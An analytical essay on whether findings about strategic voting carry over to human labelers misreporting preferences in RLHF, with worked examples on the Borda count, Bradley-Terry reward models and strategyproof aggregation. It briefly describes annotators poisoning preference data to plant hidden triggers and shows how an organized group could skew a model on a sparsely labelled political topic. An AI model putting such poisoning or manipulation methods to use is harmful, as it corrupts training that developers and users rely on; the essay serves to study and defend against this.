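# Why findings on strategic voting may not transfer to strategic feedback in AI training

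## Elections, preference data and the four differences between them

Strategic voting means casting a vote that does not match one's real preferences to get a result one likes better. In a familiar example, a supporter of a small party votes for a larger one because the small party cannot win. Researchers in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a single decision, have studied for decades when such votes help the voters who cast them, how common they are and how they affect outcomes.

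AI companies also turn many people's preferences into a single result. They ask people to compare or rate a model's answers, then train the model towards the kind of answer people approve of. A rater can face the same temptation as a voter, since a false rating may pull the model closer to what that rater wants. But findings about how much harm strategic voting does in elections may not carry over to people who rate AI outputs.

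There are reasons for doubt. A vote settles one election, whereas ratings become training data, and the trained model acts in situations that nobody rated. Raters give feedback again and again. They do not know how the company combines their ratings, and they do not know what other raters report. Any of these conditions could make a misreport more harmful or less. (A misreport, here, is a vote, rating or comparison that differs from what the person prefers, given in order to change the outcome.)

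### A false rating in numbers

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three people rate an AI response from 0 to 10. One thinks it deserves a 3, and the other two think it deserves a 6. If all three are honest and the company takes the mean, the response gets a 5. But the first rater suspects that the others will like the response, and reports 0 to compensate. The mean falls to 4, closer to the 3 this rater wanted.

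If the final rating is the median, the middle one of the three ratings, the first rater can't change it by reporting 0 instead of 3, because the median is 6 either way. In this setting the median is strategyproof, meaning that no rater can gain by misreporting, as long as each rater only wants the final rating to be close to their honest rating. But for elections with three or more candidates, Conitzer and colleagues point to proofs from the 1970s that every reasonable voting rule sometimes lets a voter gain by misreporting.

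The dishonest rater knew that the company would average the ratings, could guess that the others would say 6, and had to think about only one response, once, with no further consequences. A rater has almost none of these advantages when the ratings train a model.

### How human feedback trains a model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the usual RLHF recipe to InstructGPT, a model OpenAI built in 2022.

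The developer samples several answers to the same prompt from a language model that can already follow instructions. Labelers then say which answers they prefer. A labeler is anyone whose judgement enters the data, whether a paid contractor or an ordinary user. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers per prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, and a labeler who moves the top answer to the bottom reverses eight of them.

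Next the developer fits a reward model, which gives any answer a score *r*. The fit usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring answer *a* to answer *b* depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The fitting algorithm adjusts the scores until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. Surprising choices change the scores more than expected ones. If *a* currently leads by two points, a label in favour of *b* changes the gap about seven times as much as a label that confirms the lead.

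In the last training step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. No labeler takes part in this step. The InstructGPT team collected human rankings on 33,000 prompts and then ran this step on 31,000 prompts.

After release, users may supply new feedback by clicking a thumb up or down or choosing between two answers, and the cycle can start over. Ouyang and colleagues noted that developers can continuously collect comparisons of the newest model's answers, then repeat the reward-model and training steps. RLHF is now one of several training stages, and other AI models supply some of the judgements, but according to Lambert, leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

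### Strategic labelers, saboteurs and careless ones

False labels have several causes, and only some of them resemble strategic voting. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) give each labeler a true reward function, which measures how much any answer is worth to them. They define a strategic labeler as one who answers the comparisons as if they had a different reward function, chosen so that the final model scores higher on their true one. The misreport is therefore a whole pattern of answers. The definition excludes flipping individual labels, because a labeler who flips one may just be correcting a slip.

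A saboteur wants to make the model worse, or to make it misbehave when it receives a chosen signal. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) describe an annotator who plants a hidden trigger by preferring harmful behaviour whenever a certain phrase appears. This is called poisoning, which means putting false examples into training data to change what a model does. At the time, they considered it unclear how feasible such attacks on RLHF were.

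A strategic labeler and a saboteur both submit false data, but the strategic labeler stops at the result they want. If the other two raters in the earlier example say 4, the rater who wants a 3 now reports 1, which brings the mean to exactly 3. A saboteur reports 0, even though that pushes the mean below 3. An experiment with poisoned data can therefore show how far false labels can move a model, but a labeler who has to live with the result may not want to go that far. Even a restrained misreport can leave other people worse off. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, treat self-serving misreports as an externality, a harm that one person's choice imposes on everyone else.

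Labelers may misreport to earn more money as well as to gain influence. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) groups workers with either motive together, but only the pursuit of influence has much to do with voting. Labelers also make honest mistakes, and pay per example tempts them to cut corners, as Casper and colleagues point out. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. When ordinary disagreement is that common, an unusual label is weak evidence of strategic misreporting.

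### The Borda count

Pooling comparisons from many people amounts to a voting rule, even if nobody at the company picked one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the standard fit, under idealized conditions, ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count. This rule gives an option one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate it with 23 voters and three options:

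| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

A first place earns two points and a second place one. That gives A 20 points, B 24 and C 25, so C wins, although it has the fewest first places. An option's Borda score equals the number of pairwise comparisons it wins across all ballots. C beats A on 15 ballots and B on 10, which adds up to its 25 points.

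Voters can also gain by misreporting their preferences under this rule. Nine voters rank B first and C second. If two of them falsely rank C last, C drops to 23 points, A rises to 22, and B wins with 24.

### What separates the two settings

In that example 23 people each ranked every option, and the options were fixed before anyone voted. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, set out how far preference data depart from this:

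| | Social choice | RLHF and preference modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Options | A fixed, finite list, such as the candidates in an election | An infinite space of prompts and answers, from which people see samples |
| What people report | Often a full ranking of all options, from a fixed set of voters | Comparisons of a few options each, from people who may not represent the population |
| Result | One winner, or a short list of winners | A function that scores any option, including options nobody has seen |
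| Test of success | Formal properties of the rule, or how much benefit the winner brings | Accuracy on new prompts and answers, or the quality of the trained model |

Dai and Fleisig infer that strategyproofness is a less pressing concern in RLHF. Their table compares the structure of the two problems, but whether people gain by misreporting also depends on what they know and how often they report. Four differences between elections and preference data are relevant here.

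**Reports become training data that generalizes.** A reward model fitted to judgements of answers A, B and C will also score a new answer D, whereas ballots that rank candidates A, B and C don't count for or against a candidate D who stands next year. Reward models can also predict the choices of people whose judgements they weren't fitted to. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, fitted reward models to four of them, and predicted the choices of the fifth. The predictions were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose data had been used in the fit. A labeler's judgements therefore affect how the model scores answers that nobody rated, and how it predicts the preferences of people who gave no judgements. Generalization may also weaken the effect of a misreport, if honest labels on similar answers outweigh it.

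**Feedback is continuous and repeated.** Voting in an election ends before the votes are counted, while preference data arrive in rounds. Lambert describes a typical contract with weekly deliveries over six weeks, and Meta collected the data for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of voting rules built into machine learning, repeats Dai and Fleisig's point that candidates in an election are discrete, while in RLHF the model changes as the data come in. A false label today can therefore change which answers labelers see next month. Later rounds also give honest labelers time to correct it and the strategic labeler time to learn what works. In some projects, labels have less effect on the answers shown later. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons, for example, covered answers from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

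**The aggregation rule is unknown.** In the example with 23 voters, two of the nine B supporters could make B win under the Borda count by ranking C last. Instant runoff instead eliminates the option with the fewest first places and passes its ballots to the next choice. With honest ballots, C is eliminated and A beats B by 12 to 11, which is the worst result for the nine B supporters. Two of them can prevent it by ranking C first, so that B is eliminated and C beats A by 15 to 8. The misreport that helps under one rule is therefore the reverse of the one that helps under the other, and a voter who mixes up the rules gains nothing.

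Labelers are in a worse position than a voter with two rules to choose from, because they may not know how their judgements will be used. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and reports that the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is unknown. A user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down may be helping to train the next model or only to evaluate the current one. Some developers have asked labelers to rate the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale and then kept only which answer won, so exaggerating a mild preference had no effect.

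**Labelers lack common knowledge of what others report.** A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Published polls bring voters some way towards this. In the rating example, suppose the two people who favour a 6 expect the false 0. They can each report 9, and the mean of 0, 9 and 9 is 6, the result they wanted. Without that foresight, the first rater's misreport works. Labelers rarely have such foresight, because each sees a small part of the data, few others see the same answers, and they have no polls to consult. Nor can they safely assume that others think as they do, since InstructGPT's contractors disagreed with each other on more than a quarter of comparisons. This ignorance may weaken the incentive to misreport, but Conitzer and colleagues warn against relying on that.

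### How to measure the harm

The harm from misreporting depends on how often people misreport, how much damage each misreport causes, and how long the damage lasts. The natural measure of damage is the loss of social welfare, which is the average benefit people get from an outcome, judged by their true preferences.

A single difference between elections and AI training can have opposite effects on how often people misreport and how much damage they do. Repeated feedback gives people more chances to misreport, but it may also shorten the time each false label has an effect. Not knowing the rule that combines their feedback may discourage people from misreporting, but it doesn't limit the damage if a misreport works. Each person's influence also depends on the size of the group. If InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts were divided evenly among its contractors, each would handle more than 800, or about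 one fortieth of the data. A voter in a national election has far less influence than that, and one of millions of users giving thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings may have even less.

The total harm from misreports also can't be calculated by multiplying their number by an average amount of damage. Suppose three raters' true views are 3, 6 and 6, the final rating is the mean of their reports, and each rater's loss is the distance between that rating and their own view. If all three report honestly, the mean is 5 and the losses add up to 4. If only the first rater lies, by reporting 0, the losses add up to 5. If all three lie, reporting 0, 9 and 9, the losses add up to 3, which is less than when everyone is honest. A study that only counts strategic votes therefore doesn't show whether they did any harm.

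## What research on strategic voting found and what it assumed

In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards voters for misreporting their preferences. Their theorem is the best-known result about strategic voting, and it is easy to overinterpret.

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Holliday and Pacuit (2019), in *Strategic Voting Under Uncertainty About the Voting Method*, give exact conditions that make a voting rule open to strategic voting. The rule covers three or more candidates, lets voters rank them in any order, and always elects exactly one winner. It never elects a candidate whom every voter ranks below the same rival, and it doesn't always elect one particular voter's favourite. Under any such rule, there is at least one set of honest ballots where one voter would get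 a better winner by submitting a false ranking.

The proof considers one voter at a time, with everyone else's ballots held fixed. The voter's menu is the set of candidates they could still make win. Under a strategyproof rule, an honest ballot must always elect the voter's favourite from the menu, because otherwise the voter could lie to get it. Majority rule with two candidates meets this condition. If the other voters are tied, the menu holds both candidates and an honest vote elects the one the voter prefers. Otherwise the menu usually holds a single candidate and lying achieves nothing. With three or more candidates, the condition holds for every voter only if one voter, the dictator, always has all the candidates on their menu and everyone else always has just one.

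The theorem doesn't apply to the median rating in the earlier example. The theorem allows voters to rank the outcomes in any order, but a rater who wants a result close to their own rating can't prefer both a 0 and a 10 to a 5.

The theorem shows only that a voter can gain by lying in at least one set of ballots, and it leaves open whether the lie hurts anyone. *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting* (Kavner and Xia, 2024) describes three friends voting on an ice cream flavour. Alice wants chocolate and Bob wants vanilla. Charlie likes strawberry best, then chocolate, then vanilla. If they vote honestly, each flavour gets one vote, and vanilla may win the tie. If Charlie votes for chocolate instead, it wins with two votes, and both he and Alice are happier than they would be with vanilla.

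Three people can rank three flavours in 216 ways. If vanilla wins every three-way tie, someone can gain by misreporting in 36 of the 216 cases, or one in six. Each successful misreport gives two people a flavour they like better and one person a flavour they like less.

How often a voter can gain by voting strategically also depends on the voting rule. *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, a simulation study of eight rules, found instant runoff the least vulnerable to strategic voting and the Borda count among the most vulnerable. This matters for AI because the standard way of fitting a reward model resembles the Borda count. But vulnerability here means that voters have an opportunity to gain, and the friends' vote shows that taking it can help most people.

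Charlie also needed to know how ties were broken and how everyone else would vote. If strawberry won ties, an honest vote would have given him strawberry, his favourite, and a vote for chocolate would have lost it. Holliday and Pacuit point out that the standard theory assumes the strategic voter knows both the rule and everyone else's votes. They found cases in which uncertainty about the rule removes the incentive to misreport.

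### The chance that one ballot decides

In a large electorate, even a well-informed voter rarely gets the chance to change the result. A ballot matters only if the leading candidates are tied or one vote apart without it. Suppose *n* other people vote, *n* is even, and each independently chooses candidate A over B with probability *p*. The chance of an exact tie is

$$P(\text{tie}) = \binom{n}{n/2}\,p^{n/2}(1-p)^{n/2} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}\,\bigl(4p(1-p)\bigr)^{n/2}$$

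With 1,000,000 other voters who choose like fair coins, *p* is 0.5, the last factor equals 1, and the chance is about 1 in 1,250. At an expected split of 51 to 49, the chance falls to about 1 in 10<sup>90</sup>, because the expected number of votes for A is now 10,000 above half and the actual number typically varies by only about 500. Meir and Ghalme (2025) note in *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* that the chance shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* at an even split and exponentially at any other.

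The second figure is far too low for real elections, because nobody knows in advance that support stands at exactly 51%. If *p* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 40% and 60%, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 200,000. Ord's *Casting the Decisive Vote* derives a minimum chance of a tie by assuming only that the probabilities of the possible vote shares rise to a single peak and then fall. On at least one side of 50%, then, the probabilities rise all the way to the centre. That side covers about *n*/2 outcomes, and their total probability is at least the underdog's chance of winning, *p<sub>u</sub>*. A tie is at least as likely as the average outcome on that side, so its chance is at least 2*p<sub>u</sub>*/*n*. With a million other voters and an underdog who has a 10% chance of winning, this minimum is 1 in 5 million.

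Estimates from polls are similar in magnitude. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) estimated that the average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 US presidential election, and that the chance was about 1 in 10 million in the states where a vote mattered most.

These small chances make it almost pointless for a lone voter to misreport, but many people misreporting in the same way can still do harm. In the example with *p* between 40% and 60%, a group of 1,000 people who vote together has about a 1 in 200 chance of deciding the election.

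An election also has an all-or-nothing result, so almost any single ballot could change without affecting who wins. When ratings are averaged, however, changing one always moves the mean. With a million other ratings, reporting 0 instead of 3 lowers the mean by about three millionths, whatever the others report. The voting result therefore gives little reassurance about a project with only dozens of labelers, such as InstructGPT. It's more relevant to a product that collects ratings from millions of users, but even there it considers only the effect on who wins and leaves out anything a false rating later teaches the model.

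### When strategic votes improve the result

Charlie's compromise also works with more voters. Suppose 31 voters prefer A, then B, then C. Another 29 prefer B, then A, then C, and 40 put C first. If everyone votes honestly under plurality rule, which counts only first choices, C wins, although 60 of the 100 voters like C least. But suppose a poll shows A slightly ahead of B, so B's supporters switch to A. A then wins 60 to 40.

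Without the poll, the two groups wouldn't know which of them should switch. If both did, they would swap votes and C would still win. A published poll solves this because B's supporters can see that A is ahead, and A's supporters can assume that B's supporters have seen it.

In laboratory elections with this structure, where the subjects' pay depended on who won, polls significantly reduced how often the majority's least favourite candidate won. But *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls* (Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues, 1996) found that a candidate who would lose to each rival one-on-one still won occasionally, whatever the voting rule and with or without polls.

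Real voters seem to coordinate less well. *Majority Lost* (Capozza, Durante and George) examined elections since 1940 in 96 countries and found that in 20–30% of multiparty contests, the candidate or party that would have beaten every rival one-on-one lost. It also reports four experiments around Indian elections, with more than 4,000 participants, in which local polls shifted voting intentions by at most 2 percentage points. Telling voters what others prefer may therefore not be enough to make them act on it.

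Strategic voting can also reveal information that honest voting does not. *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2023) studies votes between two options when nobody knows for sure which is better, using a vote on stricter pandemic rules as its running example.

In a simple version, the virus is equally likely to be high-risk or low-risk, and each voter receives a private signal that is right 80% of the time. Everyone wants strict rules only if the risk is high, but rejecting the rules when the risk is high does five times as much harm as accepting them when it is low. Someone who sees a low-risk signal and has to decide alone would therefore still accept the rules, to be safe. If everyone votes that way, the rules always pass, and the signals have no effect. If people instead reject the rules whenever they see a low-risk signal, about 80% accept when the risk is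 high and 20% when it is low. A large electorate then almost always gets the result it wants, so everyone benefits from some people voting against the option they would have chosen alone.

The theorem also covers electorates that disagree. Some voters always want to accept, some always want to reject, and the rest want whichever option suits the true risk. Neither fixed camp is large enough to decide the vote alone. Han and colleagues call the option that would win if everyone knew the risk the "informed majority decision". They prove that, as the electorate grows, the probability that a pattern of voting reaches this decision approaches 100% exactly when the pattern is close to a strong equilibrium. A pattern is close to a strong equilibrium when no group can change its votes together so that none of its members loses and at least one gains more than a negligible amount. Such a pattern always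 exists. Honest voting reliably reaches the informed majority decision only if it is such a pattern.

In one of their examples, the rules need 60% of the vote to pass. Of the voters, 20% always accept, 30% always reject, and the other 50% want the rules only if the risk is high. When the risk is high, only three quarters of voters see a high-risk signal. If the undecided voters follow their signals, the rules get 57.5% and fail, although 70% of voters would want them if they knew the truth. The undecided voters can correct this by accepting 96% of the time after a high-risk signal and 48% of the time after a low-risk one. The rules then get 62% when the risk is high and 48.8% when it is low, so they pass only when the risk is high.

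Voters need to know a great deal about each other to find such a pattern. In the model, the accuracy of the signals, the prior odds of high risk and the size of each camp are all common knowledge. Suppose, for example, that 90% of people see a high-risk signal when the risk is high and 40% do when it is low, and that everyone except one strategic voter follows their signal. The strategic voter's ballot matters only if the others are tied, which is much more likely when the risk is low. With 20 other voters and even prior odds, a tie makes low risk about 8,000 times as likely as high risk, even if the strategic voter saw a high-risk signal. The strategic voter should therefore reject the rules. A labeler who doesn't know what others saw, or how they respond to it, can't reason this way.

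The theorem also covers only two options, and Han and colleagues expect more complicated results with three or more. A trained model chooses among countless possible answers, even if labelers compare only two at a time.

### When strategic votes make the result worse

Suppose 100 people vote under the Borda count. Forty-six prefer A, then B, then C, and 44 prefer B, then A, then C. The other ten put C first and are evenly split between A and B as their second choice. A and B are the serious contenders, so each side is tempted to rank the other's candidate last.

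| Who falsely ranks the main rival last | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 141 | 139 | 20 | A |
| B's supporters | 97 | 139 | 64 | B |
| A's supporters | 141 | 93 | 66 | A |
| Both groups | 97 | 93 | 110 | C |

B's supporters gain by misreporting if A's supporters stay honest. If both groups misreport, C wins, although 90 of the 100 voters like C least. By the voters' honest rankings, the winner's score falls from 141 points to 20. Either group can prevent this by staying honest, whatever the other does. So a group that expects the other to misreport is better off staying honest, because it prefers the other's candidate to C. But if each group expects the other to be honest and thinks its own candidate is slightly behind, both have a reason to misreport.

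Kavner and Xia review research on voters who change their ballots one at a time before the final decision. In the worst case under the Borda count, honest voting produces more welfare than strategic voting by a factor that grows with the number of voters. Worst cases may be rare, though. Kavner and Xia found earlier that under plurality voting, changing ballots this way raises welfare on average if every ranking is equally likely.

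In their newer results, whether strategic changes help or harm an electorate depends on what voters want. The results cover three-option elections in which two rankings are equally common and together account for most of the electorate. With a large, even number of voters, strategic changes raise average welfare if each of these rankings has a probability below 40%, and lower it if each has a probability above 40%.

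### Which assumptions hold for AI feedback

All of these findings concern a single decision, after which the ballots have no further use.

| Finding | What else it assumes | Does AI feedback meet the assumptions? |
|---|---|---|
| Under any reasonable rule for three or more options, a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting | The voter knows the rule and the other ballots | Mostly no. Labelers usually know neither, and they report repeatedly |
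| One ballot in a large electorate almost never decides | There are many voters, and the result is all or nothing | No. Labels can move scores by small amounts, training reuses them, and some projects have only dozens of labelers |
| Strategic voters can reach the decision an informed majority would want | There are two options, a known threshold and common knowledge about the electorate | No. The rule is unknown, the options are countless, and labelers know little about each other |
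| Polls can help voters unite behind a compromise | Voters know the rule and see the same information about others | Rarely. Labelers have no polls to consult |
| Ranking a rival last can elect an option that most people dislike | The rule resembles the Borda count, and voters can identify the main rival | Partly. The standard fit resembles the Borda count, but labelers may not know this or which answers are close rivals |

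## Theory of preference learning: false reports that generalize

A label that compares two AI answers, unlike a ballot, also changes the scores of answers nobody has rated. For simple reward models, theorists have worked out when this gives labelers a reason to misreport and how much damage a misreport can do.

### Where the likeness to the Borda count ends

Siththaranjan and colleagues deduce from their theorem about the Borda count that labelers, like voters under that rule, have an incentive to misreport.

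The theorem assumes that the developer has unlimited comparisons, that every pair of answers is equally likely to come up, and that the fit can give each answer any score. The last assumption rules out generalization. If each answer has its own score, labels that compare *a* with *b* can move those two up or down the ranking, but they can't change the order of *c* and *d*. The theorem therefore describes an election with a very long list of candidates.

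Real reward models compute a score from the content of an answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues study the simplest version, in which labeler *i* values answer *a* at

$$r_i(a) = \theta_i \cdot \phi(a) = \theta_{i1}\phi_1(a) + \dots + \theta_{id}\phi_d(a)$$

Here φ(*a*) lists *d* features of the answer, and the weights θ<sub>i</sub> measure how much the labeler cares about each one. The developer knows the features but has to estimate the weights.

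Suppose the features are technical detail and warmth, and a labeler prefers an answer with features (2, 1) to one with (1, 1). The answers differ only in detail, so the fit raises the weight on detail, say by 0.1. The chosen answer's score rises by 0.2 and the rejected answer's by 0.1. The score of an answer with five units of detail rises by 0.5, more than the chosen answer's, even though nobody has rated it.

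### A misreport that cancels someone else's preferences

In this model, a training method is strategyproof if

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[J_i(\text{honest report})\bigr] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[J_i(\text{any other report})\bigr]$$

for every labeler *i*, whatever data the others supply. *J<sub>i</sub>* is the benefit that labeler *i* gets from the trained model, judged by their true weights. The definition compares expected values because even an honest labeler's choices are partly random under the Bradley-Terry model.

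Kleine Buening and colleagues use an example with two labelers to show that existing methods fail this test. Labeler 1 has true weights (1, 0) and labeler 2 has (0, 1), so each cares about only one feature. The model can give answer *a*, with features (1/2, 1/2), or answer *b*, with features (3/4, 0). The training method estimates each labeler's weights separately and picks the answer with the higher total. Labeler 1 can misreport by labeling as if their weights were (1, −1).

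| | Labeler 1's reported benefit | Labeler 2's reported benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer *a*, both honest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Answer *b*, both honest | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Answer *a*, labeler 1 misreports | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Answer *b*, labeler 1 misreports | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

The misreport changes the choice from *a* to *b*. Labeler 1's true benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, labeler 2's falls from 0.5 to 0, and the total drops by a quarter. The false labels would be hard to spot because labeler 1 picks *b* over *a* 56% of the time when honest and 68% when misreporting. If labeler 2's weights are (1/2, 1/2), the same misreport works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method meant to protect whoever benefits least from the model.

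The misreport's effect on the choice between *a* and *b* could also occur in an election. But the misreport also changes the combined weights from (1, 1) to (1, 0), so the second feature no longer counts on any prompt. Suppose a user later asks something that allows two answers neither labeler has ever rated, one with features (0.1, 0) and one with (0, 5). The model gives the first answer, which is worth 0.1 to labeler 1 and nothing to labeler 2, even though the second would be worth 5 to labeler 2.

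Generalization also saves the strategic labeler work. If labeler 1 cares a little about the second feature, with true weights of (1, 0.2), the best misreport is (1, −0.8). The combined weights are then (1, 0.2), and the shared model answers every prompt as labeler 1 wants. A voter would have to work out a new misreport for each election. But to choose −0.8, labeler 1 must know labeler 2's weights and how the developer combines the two sets of weights.

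### One labeler against ten

Kleine Buening and colleagues use a second construction to show that a single strategic labeler can eliminate almost all the benefit. Suppose there are eleven labelers and three features. Ten labelers have weights (1, 0, 0) and the eleventh has (0, 1, 0). The model can give answer *a*, with features (0.990, 0, 0), or answer *b*, with features (0, 0.1, 0.995).

If everyone is honest, *a* has a total benefit of about 9.9 and *b* has 0.1, so the model gives *a*. The eleventh labeler gets nothing from *a*. If this labeler instead claims weights of (0, 0, 10), the reported total for *b* rises to 9.95, compared with 9.90 for *a*, and the model switches to *b*. The eleventh labeler gains 0.1 and no one else gains, while the true total benefit falls from about 9.9 to 0.1.

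No labeler cares about the third feature, including the one who claims to. It is useful to that labeler only because *b* has a lot of it and *a* has none. Since the other ten labelers are indifferent to it, none of their labels count against the false claim. A voter can't do this, because a ballot can rank only the candidates.

The result, which the abstract describes as "arbitrarily large misalignment" from one strategic labeler, depends on two conditions that developers can control. One is that a labeler is allowed to claim to care almost ten times as much as anyone else. If the developer scaled everyone's weights to the same length, the eleventh labeler could add at most 1 point to *b*, far short of 9.9. The proof works for any number of labelers only because it assumes that honest labelers care less as their number grows. With 1,000 honest labelers, each with a weight of 1, the false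 claim would have to be about 995.

The other condition is that the developer estimates each labeler's weights separately. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeler shows strong preferences by choosing consistently. The false claim amounts to picking *b* over *a* in all but one of about 21,000 comparisons, while the ten honest labelers pick *a* only 73% of the time. Fitting each labeler separately turns this consistency into a huge estimated benefit. In standard RLHF, the developer pools the labels and counts each one equally. If the eleven labelers all compare *a* with *b* equally often, the misreport lowers *a*'s share of the choices from 71% to 66%, and *a* still wins.

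### What it costs to rule out misreporting

A developer might respond by using only strategyproof methods. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, such a method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible total benefit, where *k* is the number of labelers. They treat each answer as a candidate and apply the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method must either follow one labeler or always choose from the same two answers.

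Suppose the method always picks the answer that one particular labeler out of eleven likes best. That answer is worth 1 to this labeler and almost nothing to the other ten. Another answer is worth 1 to each of the ten and slightly less than 1 to this labeler. The method picks the first answer, for a total value of about 1 instead of about 11. The bound also holds for methods that choose partly at random, and more data doesn't help.

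To do better, the developer has to make assumptions about the problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose an algorithm called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeler's choices most probable. The algorithm estimates each labeler's weights, with a margin of error, and takes the median of each feature's weight across labelers. It then picks the model behaviour that has the best worst-case result if the true weights can lie anywhere within the margins of error.

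The eleven labelers report ten 1s and a 0 for the weight on the first feature, so the median is 1. For the third feature, they report ten 0s and a 10, so the median is 0. The combined weights are (1, 0, 0), so the model gives *a* and the false claim has no effect.

With exact estimates, honesty is always a labeler's best strategy under this algorithm. With limited data, estimation errors can leave some room for gain. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gain from misreporting is at most

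$$C\,\kappa_i\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where *C* is a constant, *n* is the number of comparisons per labeler, and κ<sub>i</sub> measures how poorly labeler *i*'s examples cover the things the model might do. Four times as many comparisons halve this limit.

If labelers are honest, the loss of average benefit is on the order of √(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*), with the second term also multiplied by a measure of coverage. Adding labelers shrinks the first term but raises the second. To double the number of labelers without raising the second term, the developer needs four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total.

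These guarantees hold only if the model can adjust each feature independently of the others, so that, for example, making answers shorter never makes them less thorough. The welfare guarantee also relies on the median approaching the average as the number of labelers grows, which happens when preferences are spread evenly around the average. But if 45% of labelers give a feature a weight of 10 and 55% give it 0, the average is 4.5 and the median is 0, however many labelers there are. The algorithm resists exaggeration partly because strong preferences have little influence on its result, and in this example the real, strong preferences of a large minority have no influence.

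### Does a huge number of possible answers make misreporting harmless?

Dai and Fleisig call strategyproofness "a less pressing concern" when there are very many alternatives and the result is a scoring rule rather than one winner. They make this claim in a single sentence and don't prove it. The two reasons need separate tests.

If each answer has its own score, a false report about one pair has less effect when there are more answers. An answer's Borda score is an average over all its rivals, so one pair contributes half of the score when there are three answers and about a thousandth when there are 1,000. With 1,000 answers, a labeler would have to misreport on many pairs to change one answer's score much.

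In a model that scores features, the number of answers gives no such protection, because a misreport changes a weight that applies to every answer. A large choice of answers can even help the strategic labeler. Suppose the eleven labelers compare pairs that differ by one unit in a single feature, and the developer pools their labels. The ten honest labelers are indifferent to the third feature and choose at random, while the eleventh always picks the answer with more of it. The reward model learns a weight of about 0.90 on the first feature and 0.18 on the third. An answer with one unit of the first feature then scores 0.90, but an answer with five units of the third scores 0.91 and wins, though it benefits nobody. Such an extreme answer is unlikely to be available if the model can choose between only two. In the last step of RLHF, however, the training algorithm searches for high-scoring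 answers among a vast number of possibilities, and only the penalty for drifting from the starting model limits how far it goes.

Dai and Fleisig's other reason is that the result is a score, which also has mixed effects. A labeler almost always changes the score slightly, while a voter has a tiny chance of deciding the whole election. In the earlier example, with a million other voters and expected support anywhere between 40% and 60%, one ballot had about a 1 in 200,000 chance of changing the result.

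For comparison, suppose a million labels concern a feature that matters on every prompt, and they split evenly. Changing one label moves the score gap by about four millionths of a point. If the gap between the model's two best answers is equally likely to be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5 points, that change reverses the model's choice on about four prompts in a million. For a product that gives 100 million answers a day, about 400 answers would change.

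This influence is certain, but it does little harm as long as the honest scores measure average benefit correctly. The model changes its answer only where the two options were almost equally good, so each change loses about two millionths of a point on average. If 1,000 people change their labels in the same way, the gap moves 1,000 times as far. The model then changes its answer on 1,000 times as many prompts, and each change does 1,000 times as much harm on average, so the total harm is a million times as large. The harm from a coordinated misreport therefore grows with the square of the group's size, at least while the group is a small part of the total.

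Dai and Fleisig's judgement therefore seems right for a lone labeler in a large, well-covered dataset, but it is less convincing for organized groups. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that people who understand the rule can influence the result by choosing which comparisons to provide, as well as how to label them.

### Topics that few labels cover

Suppose a company trains on 1,000,000 comparisons, but only 200 of them concern a particular political dispute, and an organized group labels 150 of those 200. If group members label honestly, they choose the answer that favours their side in 90 of their 150 comparisons. The other labelers choose it in 5 of their 50, so the group's side gets 95 of the 200 labels and loses. If group members instead choose their own side every time, it gets 155 labels and wins.

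The group has changed 60 labels, or 0.006% of the data. If 1% of the product's 100 million daily answers concern the dispute, those 60 labels affect a million answers a day. In an election, 150 people among a million voters would be unlikely to decide the result, because every ballot counts in the same contest.

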